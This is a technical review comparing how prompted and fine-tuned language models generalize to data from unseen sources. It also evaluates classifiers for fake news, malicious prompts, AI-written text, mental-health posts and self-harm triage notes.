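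This is a mild shift, because the sentences in SST-2 also come from Rotten Tomatoes, so it is surprising that the small models' performance fell so much. The result does not show how well the larger models would perform after a shift from film reviews to tweets. The small models would probably lose less with ordinary labels, since the word "positive" already provides most of the information they need for the task.

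The BOSS results cover larger shifts with ordinary labels. On ten of the datasets, Yuan and colleagues compared demonstrations from the in-distribution source with demonstrations from the test source. Switching to the test source raised gpt-3.5-turbo's score by an average of 1.1 points and lowered text-davinci-003's by 1.0. On average, using demonstrations from a different source than the test data barely affected these models' scores.

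Question answering was the main exception. gpt-3.5-turbo's score on NewsQA rose from 50.37 to 56.63 when the demonstrations came from NewsQA instead of SQuAD. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the NewsQA demonstrations helped because passage lengths and question styles vary between the datasets. The demonstrations may also show how long an answer should be.

Large models can follow their demonstrations even when the labels are wrong. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* also describes an experiment with swapped labels in the demonstrations. When all the labels were swapped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it usually followed the swapped labels. The accuracy of the base GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance. A large model could therefore learn the wrong convention from its demonstrations if two sources use the same label differently,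 as star ratings and tweet annotations do with "neutral". Using an instruction without demonstrations would avoid this source of error.

### Other differences between the models

These comparisons can't show that prompting is why the large models are more robust, because the models differ in much more than whether they are prompted or fine-tuned. The reason one model is better doesn't matter to someone choosing between GPT-5 and BERT.

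Size is the most obvious difference. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion weights. On ANLI, this reduced the gap to the best prompted model with in-distribution demonstrations from 14.7 points to 4.9. On the adversarial questions of AdvQA, the gap disappeared (57.48 against 57.58). On DynaSent and SearchQA, the larger T5 remained far behind. So size explains some of the prompted models' advantage, but apparently not all of it.

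**Instruction tuning**, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as written instructions, can matter more than size. NeuralChat is a version of Mistral 7B trained further on instructions and answers. Calderon and colleagues found that it scored 92.4 across domains in sentiment analysis, compared with 80.9 for Mistral. In NLI, Orca, a 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 with further training based on GPT-4's output, scored 74.4 across domains, compared with 56.3 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. Some of the robustness that people attribute to prompting may therefore come from this earlier training.

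Such training can also include labeled examples of the task being tested. The model then needs no demonstrations because it has in effect already been fine-tuned, possibly on text from several sources. The term "zero-shot" correctly describes the prompt used to get its score, but gives little information about the model's training data.

**Pretraining data** also differs. The large models were trained on far more text than BERT, most of it more recent. Yuan and colleagues warn that this text may have included the test examples, which would inflate the large models' scores. GPT-5's training data could likewise have included the exam questions, since four of the five datasets had been used in published research for years.

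Label conventions can help or hurt either kind of model. Fine-tuning teaches a model how one group of annotators applies the labels, which helps if the test set's annotators apply them the same way. A zero-shot model relies on the meaning of "hate speech" or "neutral" it acquired in training. If the test set's annotators meant something else, the model will be marked wrong for answers that many people would accept.

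### Fine-tuning on more than one source

The comparisons so far are mostly between a large model and a small one trained on a single dataset, which is a weak form of fine-tuning. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) tests NLI models on psychology, engineering and public health, three scientific fields absent from their training data. Small models performed about equally well when fine-tuned on either of two existing datasets. Training on both together improved their scores in all three fields, although the combined training set was larger as well as more diverse.

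A developer can also fine-tune a large model. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) note that earlier studies of hate speech found prompted large models only marginally better than fine-tuned ones like BERT. They combined 36 English hate speech datasets, reconciled the labels and used the data to fine-tune a model based on Qwen3. They report the best results so far on in-domain benchmarks and substantial improvements on other domains and languages.

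In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' output, using a large model zero-shot worked better than fine-tuning when the only available training data came from another domain. The Qwen3 result may have been so different because that model was trained on 36 datasets and so could not do well by learning the habits of one group of annotators, but the tasks differ too much to be sure.

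*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) argues that small fine-tuned models remain the practical choice for moderation, because a platform has to score every post and a large model costs much more per post. A company that classifies only a few thousand exam questions a year can afford a large model. For the exam questions above, prompting GPT-5 would have been better than using a BERT model trained on somebody else's labels, and training BERT on several hundred of the company's own labeled questions might have been better still.

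## Prompting and fine-tuning compared on the same model

To test whether prompting itself makes a model more robust, researchers can take one pretrained model, prompt one copy, fine-tune another and give both the same labeled examples. Let θ₀ be the pretrained weights, D the labeled examples and x a new input. The prompted copy estimates the probability of a label y as

P(y | D, x; θ₀)

and the fine-tuned copy estimates it as

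P(y | x; θ_D)

where θ_D stands for the weights after training on D. Both copies have the same size, architecture and pretraining text, including any test examples that text happened to contain. If their scores differ, the cause must be how they use D, or details such as the wording of the prompt and the length of training.

### Sixteen examples, seven model sizes

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, using seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. They drew 16 labeled examples from MNLI, RTE (a smaller NLI dataset) or QQP, and used them either as demonstrations in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They repeated this with ten different samples. The out-of-distribution tests were the lexical overlap part of HANS for the NLI models and PAWS for the QQP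 models, so the experiment tests reliance on spurious cues rather than generalization to new domains.

The comparison used pattern-based fine-tuning, which phrases each item as a question and trains the model to continue with "Yes" or "No". This method reuses the pretrained output layer instead of adding a new one, and it makes the task look similar to how it appears in a prompt.

The table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned models' average HANS score was than that of prompted models of the same size. The researchers chose the fine-tuned checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) by their in-distribution scores.

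| OPT model | Examples from MNLI | Examples from RTE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion weights | 1 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1 | 3 |
| 6.7 billion | 9 | 12 |
| 13 billion | 8 | 11 |
| 30 billion | 0 | −2 |

Fine-tuning was well ahead of prompting at two model sizes and about even with it at the others. On Pythia, another family of models, fine-tuning on RTE led by 8 points at 6.9 billion parameters and by 6 points at 12 billion.

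In the same data, prompting and fine-tuning with RTE examples did equally well on HANS at 125 million weights, but the prompted 30-billion model scored 11 points higher than the fine-tuned 125-million model. Comparing only those last two models, which differ in size as well as method, could mislead someone into concluding that prompting is more robust.

Fine-tuning came out ahead partly because prompting worked so badly. When prompted with MNLI demonstrations, most models scored close to what they would have got on HANS by always giving the same answer, and even the largest did well in only four of ten runs. OPT was also weak at prompted tasks by later standards. With 30 billion parameters, the prompted model averaged 71.4% on MNLI without the neutral items and 61.7% on RTE. The results on QQP are little help in judging either method, since only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better on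 QQP itself than always giving the same answer would.

These results refute the idea that fine-tuning always generalizes worse than prompting, but they don't establish the reverse. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at 30 billion weights, but the table does not support this. Their conclusion seems to rest on other results, for which they chose checkpoints by HANS score.

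### Choosing a checkpoint

Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints. Mosbach and colleagues compared three rules for choosing one: take the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score, the last checkpoint, or the one with the best out-of-distribution score.

Only the largest models did well on HANS under the first rule, but smaller models also did well under the third. For example, seven of the ten models with 2.7 billion weights trained on RTE scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. The last checkpoint often did well on HANS after training on RTE but usually did poorly after training on MNLI. A model may therefore be robust for part of fine-tuning even though its in-distribution score does not show it.

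A developer needs labeled examples from the new distribution to find the checkpoints that do well on it. To see how many are needed, the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on 128 examples and measured its HANS accuracy throughout training, on both the whole test set and 50 random items. The two measurements correlated at 0.99, so 50 examples were enough to pick out the good checkpoints.

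This worked because the differences were large. In some runs, accuracy on HANS changed dramatically within a few training steps. For a model that is right 75% of the time, the standard error of a score based on 50 items is

√(0.75 · 0.25 / 50) ≈ 0.06

or 6 points. Fifty items can easily distinguish a checkpoint that scores 55% from one that scores 85%, but not one that scores 75% from one that scores 78%.

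Those 50 examples also change the comparison because they come from the test distribution and are about three times as many as the 16 that the models learned from in the main experiment. A developer who had them could put some in the prompt or train on them. Scores that depend on them therefore show what fine-tuning can achieve with a little help from the target data, rather than without any.

Fine-tuning's out-of-distribution results can be modest when checkpoints are chosen by in-distribution score. Boglioni and colleagues chose checkpoints this way when they fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter OPT model on 128 MNLI examples. It scored 89.0% on MNLI but 59.3% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that success on one challenge set does not reliably predict success on another, so a checkpoint chosen for its HANS score may be no better on PAWS or on text from a new domain.

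Mosbach and colleagues found that the larger models' HANS scores rose with the number of fine-tuning examples, even when the checkpoint was chosen by in-distribution score. The smallest models improved only in-distribution.

### When the wording of a prompt stops helping

The advantage of fine-tuning with a prompt-like pattern over fine-tuning with a new output layer depends on the amount of data. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu and colleagues compared the two on BERT Base. They trained on samples of different sizes and interpolated between the results to compare the methods at equal in-distribution accuracy.

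With few examples, the prompt-based version needed less data to reach a given accuracy and was more robust on average. Both advantages shrank as the training set grew and were essentially gone by about 1,000 examples in NLI and about 130 in sentiment analysis. A developer with several thousand labeled reviews would have little reason to expect that phrasing the task as a prompt would improve transfer.

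Some results also differ from the average. For models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, prompt-based fine-tuning reduced the amount of labeled data needed but did not improve robustness.

Liu and colleagues also tested zero-shot prompting, which should be the most robust method if models lose robustness by learning the peculiarities of their labeled training data. Its scores were on or below the trend line of the prompt-based fine-tuned models, so avoiding the labeled data did not make a model more robust than its accuracy predicted. The study did not include prompts with demonstrations.

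### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism by which fine-tuning could damage what a model learned in pretraining. They divide a model into lower layers, which turn an input into features, and an output layer, which turns the features into an answer. Standard fine-tuning starts the output layer from random weights and then changes both parts together.

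A small example shows why this can be harmful. Suppose a model scores reviews by

score = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where x₁ counts phrases that praise kitchen goods, such as "sturdy handle", and x₂ counts phrases that praise novels, such as "gripping plot". Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature in parentheses counts praise of either kind. The correct score is 2 for each phrase, and the training reviews are all about kitchen goods, so x₂ is always 0.

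If only the output weight v changes, training ends at v = 2. The model is then right about both kinds of phrase.

Now suppose that everything changes, starting from v = 0. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to these quantities:

- v: error · b₁x₁
- b₁: error · v · x₁
- b₂: error · v · x₂ = 0

Training raises v and b₁ together, but b₂ stays at 1 because no training review contains a phrase about novels. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training stops when v · b₁ = 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. A kitchen phrase then gets the correct score of 2, but a phrase about novels gets 1.25 · 1 = 1.25.

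Both models fit the training data perfectly. The second is wrong about novels because its output weight adapted to a feature that changed only for kitchen goods. A lower learning rate does not help, because the calculation already assumes tiny steps. Stopping early does not help either, because v never reaches 2. Training the output weight first does help, because the error is already zero at v = 2 and later fine-tuning changes nothing.

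Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear models, then tested the idea on real networks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Train the output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train the output layer, then fine-tune everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% even when the out-of-distribution scores were used to choose the stopping point and learning rate, compared with 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

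But all ten of their distribution shifts involve images, and three of them account for most of the 7-point gap. Full fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely replicate the training data. This pattern fits the theory, which predicts that distortion should matter when the pretrained features are good and the new inputs differ greatly from the training inputs. Many of the text shifts studied, such as the move from one cuisine to another in restaurant reviews, are probably too mild for distortion to matter much.

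*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to transformers and text, and identifies a second reason why training the output layer first reduces distortion. That first stage makes the layer's weights larger, so a smaller change in the features is enough to produce the same correction in the output. In their approximation, doubling the weights halves the change needed. The larger weights can also make the model's predicted probabilities less accurate, which a simple rescaling afterward can correct. Their experiments on several text datasets are consistent with the analysis.

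The mechanism does not apply directly to the OPT experiments because, as Boglioni and colleagues point out, pattern-based fine-tuning has no randomly initialized output layer. Its good results therefore do not contradict the theory. They may even fit it, since Mosbach and colleagues found that fine-tuning on RTE worked better overall with the pretrained output layer than with a new one. The theory might also explain why this advantage fades with more data, because fine-tuning on a larger training set updates the features of more kinds of input. None of these studies tested that explanation.

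### Learning facts from a prompt or from training

The experiments described so far teach a model a task, such as recognizing entailment. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) instead taught a model new facts and tested what it could infer from them. They used invented facts so that the model could not know them from pretraining. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the facts or put the facts in its prompt.

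| Material | Amount | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 descriptions | Choose the name that fits a description, after seeing the name first in training | Prompting near 100%, fine-tuning near 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 100, each repeated in ten examples | Reverse the comparison | Prompting somewhat better |
| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 | Draw the conclusion | Prompting much better |
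| Invented categories and properties | 2,200 short articles | Reversals, syllogisms, and inferences about barely mentioned categories | Prompting better on the first two, little difference on the third |

In the comparison test, for example, a model that has learned "femp are more dangerous than glon" must decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.

The near-zero score on celebrities is lower than the 25% that guessing among four names would give. The training data presented some celebrities with the name first and others in both orders. The fine-tuned model always chose a name that had appeared at the end of a description, regardless of the question. This failure reflects fine-tuning on one kind of data more than a general inability to reverse facts. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals about the invented categories, where other articles offered indirect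 support.

The OPT experiment and the celebrity test give models different tasks, so their seemingly opposite results don't conflict. An NLI item contains everything needed to answer it, and the labeled examples only show what the task is. In the celebrity test, the answer depends on a particular sentence in the training material. A prompted model can reread that sentence, while a fine-tuned one has to retrieve it from its weights when the question gives the end of the sentence and asks for the beginning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one, an analogy that fits the celebrity test especially well.

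The models also differ. Gemini's prompt could hold a whole dataset, or an eighth of one for the largest datasets, whereas OPT's could not hold even 32 RTE examples. When Lampinen and colleagues repeated the test of invented categories on a smaller Gemini model with 8 billion weights, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some parts, including the syllogisms. Prompting also did much worse on the celebrities when nonsense words replaced their names.

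The OPT experiments are more relevant to someone moving a sentiment classifier to a new kind of review, while the Gemini experiments are more relevant to a company that wants a model to answer questions about its own documents.

Fine-tuning can also gain much of prompting's advantage. Lampinen and colleagues had a prompted model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training material, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as prompting on the celebrity questions and better on many of the other tests. The additions stated the same facts in more of the forms that the tests required.

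### More models and longer prompts

Newer comparisons still disagree, partly because researchers differ in how carefully they fine-tune. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on tasks with a hidden regularity, such as an answer that depends on whether a number is odd or even. Prompted models picked up the regularity quickly, while fine-tuned ones improved only a little, even with thousands of times more examples. But Ghosh and colleagues object that the fine-tuned models saw their data only once. They object similarly to the question-answering study by Awadalla and colleagues, which found prompting more robust than fine-tuning with two to five passes over the data.

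Ghosh and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning on 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each model had to learn an artificial language, a set of digit strings produced by fixed rules. The researchers fine-tuned for up to 50 passes over the training examples, repeated the examples up to 16 times when prompting, and compared the best result from each method. They scored each model by how well its probabilities separated valid strings from strings with a single error, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

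With 512 or more examples, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Prompting results varied much more. With up to 32 examples, model family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Replacing the digits with tokens that are rare in pretraining text made prompting worse, although the rules were the same.

The researchers then changed between one and five of the rules and tested the models on the resulting languages. Fine-tuning lost its lead, and the two methods performed about equally. Both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

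This tie is weaker evidence about robustness than it seems, because one of the changes replaced the sequence 1 2 3 with 1 3 2, which the original language does not allow in that position. A model that had learned the original rules perfectly could reasonably treat the new sequence as an error. The test therefore resembles a change in the correct label more than a change in the kind of text.

Ghosh and colleagues got a different result on MNLI, where fine-tuning was ahead whether or not the genre matched the training examples. They attribute the difference to MNLI's vague boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text and to possible contamination. But most users care about genres of English, and on these Ghosh and colleagues, like Mosbach and colleagues, found no loss of robustness from fine-tuning.

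Prompts can now hold many more examples than they once could, but models don't always use them well. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in a prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data, while performance with prompts dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples.

The source of the examples still matters in long prompts. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) tested translation into languages with little available text. In every language, example translations from Wikipedia, the same source as the test sentences, worked better than examples from the Bible. Fifty examples chosen because they shared words with the test sentence worked as well as 250 random ones.

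In the same study, researchers fine-tuned an open model with LoRA to translate from English into Efik, a Nigerian language, and then added examples to its prompt. The examples improved the translations further, even though they came from the same pool as the fine-tuning data.

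## Tests of classifiers on data from unseen sources

Schools, employers and publishers use classifiers to detect AI-written text, and software companies use them to block malicious prompts. These classifiers often receive text from sources that were not in their training data. Several studies from 2026 therefore exclude a whole dataset, topic or hospital from training and test on it. Compared with most of the experiments described so far, these studies test newer models, on tasks where errors have practical consequences, and with a real change of source. They are also less controlled, because a new source usually differs in topic, length, labeling and class balance all at once.

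### Why random splits give high scores

Most researchers test a classifier on a random split of the labeled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. Either way, every source supplies both training and test examples, so a feature that merely identifies the source is as useful in the test as in training.

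In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a widely used collection of real and fake news whose real articles all come from the Reuters news agency. The word "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored an F1 of 99.4 on a random split. Removing the agency's name and duplicate articles lowered the score only to 98.1, and deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered it to 92.6. The classifier had learned to recognize Reuters' house style. The deleted words included "said" and weekday names, which are typical of Reuters reports, and "video" and "image", which are typical of web pages.

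Verma then tested three classifiers trained on this collection, including a fine-tuned DistilBERT, on short political statements that fact-checkers had rated. None of them beat a program that always gives the more common answer. The statements average 18 words and the training articles about 415, so the change of format may partly explain the poor results.

### Holding out whole datasets

Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents a classifier from seeing the test source during training. It takes several datasets for the same task and works as follows:

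1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once, then combine the results.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this procedure to classifiers that flag malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful content or attempts to make a model disregard its instructions. The data consist of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged. The main classifier is a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The probe computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in Llama's last-layer activations for a prompt, and training changes only the probe's weights, not Llama's.

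The results are in AUC, as in the hate speech comparison. If two malicious prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the malicious prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, so the AUC is 0.75. The Llama probe's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. The share of pairs in which the harmless prompt scored higher rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

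| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A developer choosing between these probes by cross-validation would slightly prefer either Qwen model to Llama, although both do much worse on unseen datasets.

Recognizing the dataset is especially useful here because six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Always guessing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time, based on the published counts. Another linear classifier identified the dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy, so a classifier trained on them could use this information. Single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap, however, because accuracy on five datasets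 with a more even mix of labels was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was absent from training.

The harm to users is clearest for the Enron emails, a collection of harmless business messages. The Llama probe classified 99.2% of them correctly when its training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it included none. False alarms rose from about one email in 125 to about one in six, although the two figures come from different samples.

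Some of the drop in AUC may come from how Fomin combined the results. Each held-out dataset has its own classifier, and the overall AUC compares scores across all of them. If one classifier gives high scores to everything in its test set, harmless prompts from that set will outrank malicious prompts from another, even if the classifier separates the two well within its own set. A developer who needs one fixed threshold for all sources would have the same problem, so the overall AUC is still relevant in practice.

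High scores on the training source can hide even larger differences on unseen data. Girón and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights to detect hate speech. The version trained on MHS had an AUC of 0.912 on MHS, and the version trained on HateXplain had 0.924 on HateXplain. On HateCheck, which neither version had seen, the MHS version scored 0.965 and the HateXplain version scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. Most of the other large models trained on HateXplain did well on HateCheck, so the low score may have come from one bad training run, which the score on HateXplain would not have revealed.

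### AI-written text from new topics and benchmarks

In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on progressively larger changes of source. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MAGE, a collection of texts by people and 27 language models in ten domains, including news and reviews. They first trained it on nine domains and tested it on the tenth, with the same set of language models throughout. They then trained it on MAGE and tested it on other benchmarks, which differed from MAGE in both the kind of text and the models that wrote it.

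Wrongly accusing a person of using AI is a serious error, so the researchers also report the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. The last column gives this share for a detector trained on the test benchmark itself.

| Test data | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught after training on the same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
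| MAGE, all domains in training | 0.982 | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| MAGE, domain held out (average of ten) | 0.934 | 58.8% | – |
| IntelLabs, peer reviews | 0.931 | 52.9% | 99.9% |
| MIRAGE, mixed text | 0.787 | 24.2% | 78.4% |
| FAID, academic text | 0.718 | 3.8% | 92.4% |
| HC3, answers to questions | 0.988 | 89.6% | not tested |

Leaving out one domain lowered scores by about 21 points on average, though this is approximate because the first two rows use different splits of MAGE. The share detected ranged from 27.4% on one set of news articles to 86.6% on online debates.

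The losses on three of the four other benchmarks were larger. Detectors trained on those benchmarks did well on them, so their texts are not simply harder to classify. The target drops, as Calderon and colleagues use the term, are 47 points for IntelLabs, 54 for MIRAGE and 89 for FAID. Differences in labeling may explain part of these drops. MIRAGE, for instance, labels human text as machine-generated if a language model has polished it.

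HC3 is an exception, since the detector did better on it than on MAGE. All of HC3's machine-written answers come from an early version of ChatGPT, which probably makes them easier to recognize. A new source can be easier than the training source, as IMDb was for the sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews.

Training on more sources did not reliably improve detection on an unseen one. Shen and colleagues trained detectors on three benchmarks at a time and tested them on the fourth. The best of these had an AUC of 0.868 on MIRAGE, compared with 0.828 for the best detector trained on a single other benchmark. But on FAID, the best detector trained on three benchmarks scored 0.828, while one trained on 1,000 texts from MIRAGE scored 0.920.

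### High confidence on unfamiliar text

Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretrained transformers were better than older models at assigning lower confidence to unfamiliar text, but Shen and colleagues' detector almost never did so. They tested it on 10,000 texts from the held-out MAGE domains, half of them human-written. The detector gave one of the two answers a probability of at least 95% in 99.4% of cases, and only 69% of those answers were correct.

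The detector labeled 60.4% of the human texts as machine-written with near certainty, but it rarely mistook machine-written texts for human ones.

A detector with an average AUC of 0.934 can still be wrong about most human texts, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a human text gets 0.97 and a machine-written one 0.999, the pair counts as correct, but a school using a threshold of 0.95 would flag both. A higher threshold would help, but choosing it requires human text from the new domain. The 58.8% in the table already assumes such text is available, because the researchers set the threshold separately for each held-out domain.

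A few labeled examples helped somewhat. Shen and colleagues trained a second version of the detector to adapt quickly, then gave it ten human-written and ten machine-written texts from the new domain. It detected 62.5% of machine-written texts at a 1% false alarm rate. Combining its predictions with those of the original detector raised this to 69.0%.

*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that fine-tuned detectors rely mainly on how predictable a text is to a language model, so they can flag careful, formal human prose, which is also predictable. One RoBERTa detector flagged 56% of formal human essays at a threshold meant to produce a 1% false-alarm rate.

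Overconfidence also appears in work on mental health. Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, fine-tuned four transformers to label posts as normal or as showing depression, anxiety or stress. They measured confidence with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into groups b by confidence and compares each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

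ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in the group and n is the total. A model that is 90% confident about every post but right on 60% of them has an ECE of 0.30.

For BERT and RoBERTa, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell from about 0.99 on the original source to about 0.64 on Reddit and 0.60 on Twitter. Their expected calibration error (ECE) rose from at most 0.06 on the original source to 0.22 to 0.23 on Reddit and about 0.51 on Twitter. BERT classified only 46% of the tweets correctly, and its ECE of 0.506 implies an average confidence of about 97% if it was consistently overconfident. The other two models had earlier been trained on data that included the source of the Reddit test.

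These losses probably overstate the effect of changing platforms. The Reddit and Twitter datasets had emotion labels, which the researchers converted to stress labels, so an angry tweet counted as "stress". Some of the confident predictions counted as errors may be reasonable answers to the original question.

The study also shows that correcting a model's confidence and improving its accuracy require different methods. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Pall and Yadav chose the constant using labeled posts from the new platform, 625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter. This reduced ECE by 88% but changed AUC by less than 0.01. Fine-tuning on the same posts raised AUC by an average of 0.216.

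### Emergency notes from three hospitals

In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to find cases of self-harm in the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive. They used notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital for training, and tested the classifiers on notes from that hospital and from two others, Latrobe Regional Health and Sunshine Hospital.

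Only 1% to 2% of the notes describe self-harm, so the researchers used AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing would score about 0.01. ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT with further pretraining on medical records, scored 0.880 in Melbourne, 0.856 at Latrobe and 0.737 at Sunshine. In the researchers' own system, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, selects possible cases and summarizes the evidence. A simple classifier then classifies each case using the note and the summary. This system scored 0.887 in Melbourne, 0.884 at Latrobe and 0.816 at Sunshine.

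The researchers also trained this system's final classifier on notes from Sunshine itself, which raised the score there only to 0.824. The source drop from Melbourne to Sunshine is 0.071, but the target drop is 0.008. Most of the lower score therefore reflects harder notes or less consistent labels at Sunshine, not poor transfer. The Sunshine training set had fewer positive cases (644 compared with 1,082), so the true target drop could be somewhat larger. Poor transfer may explain more of ClinicalBERT's larger loss, but the researchers did not report this comparison for it.

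The two versions had similar AUPRCs but would create different amounts of work. At the chosen thresholds, 71.0% of the notes flagged by the Melbourne version were true cases, compared with 80.5% for the version trained at Sunshine. On the 243,628 test notes, the Melbourne version would raise roughly 890 false alarms and the Sunshine version 480, although the Melbourne version also found more of the true cases. The ordinary AUC would not reveal this problem, because a few hundred false alarms have little effect on it when there are 240,000 negative notes. The system's AUC was 0.985 in both Melbourne and Sunshine.

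### Separating the causes of a loss

Two of these studies also tested classifiers on newer text from the same sources. When Chen and colleagues tested their system on later notes from the Melbourne hospital, its score fell only from 0.887 to 0.881. Verma found almost no loss when the test articles were newer than the training articles but came from the same publishers. In these two cases, a new period lowered scores much less than a new source or topic did.

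Verma also trained on some subject sections of the news collection and tested on others. The word-based classifier's F1 fell from 99.1 to 80.7, but the share of fake articles also fell, from 46% to 12%. When fake articles are rarer, the same rate of false alarms lowers precision. After Verma removed real articles to restore the original share, F1 was 94.3, so most of the apparent loss came from the change in class balance.

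DistilBERT scored 99.9 on the random split but only 68.9 on the new subjects, even with the class balance restored. Hendrycks and colleagues found the reverse on film reviews, where pretrained transformers transferred better than word-based models. DistilBERT may have learned the publishers' styles more thoroughly. The result comes from one unusual collection, in which style almost completely determines the label.

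Fomin tried to remove the information that identifies a dataset by deleting the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguished the datasets. This lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also help in recognizing malicious prompts. Six other methods, including giving small datasets more weight, changed accuracy by at most about one point.

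The result of a held-out test also depends on which similar datasets remain in the training data. Fomin's collection includes two datasets of harmful requests. Average accuracy on them was 71.1% when only the tested dataset was left out of the training data, but 44.6% when both were left out.

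## Tests on tasks left out of training

A self-harm classifier used at a new hospital still performs the same task, but people often use general models for tasks that may never have had labeled examples in the training data. To measure how well a model handles such tasks, researchers can train it on many tasks, leave out one kind entirely, and then test it on that kind with written instructions.

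Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as written instructions, made it practical to test models on tasks left out of training. Every task then has text as its input and output, so the tuned model can attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it.

### FLAN and T0

Wei, Bosma and colleagues named the method instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 groups by type of task and wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset. To test natural language inference (NLI), they tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on every dataset except those for NLI. They then gave it a premise, a hypothesis and a list of permitted answers, and asked whether the premise implied the hypothesis. They tuned a fresh copy of the model for each withheld group, and called the tuned model FLAN.

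When neither model had demonstrations, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It still beat GPT-3 on 10 when only GPT-3 had demonstrations. These counts use the prompt template that scored best on labeled development data from the withheld task, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph. FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven such tasks. Pretraining had already taught the model to continue text, so instructions added little. In models with 8 billion weights or fewer, tuning lowered scores on withheld tasks.

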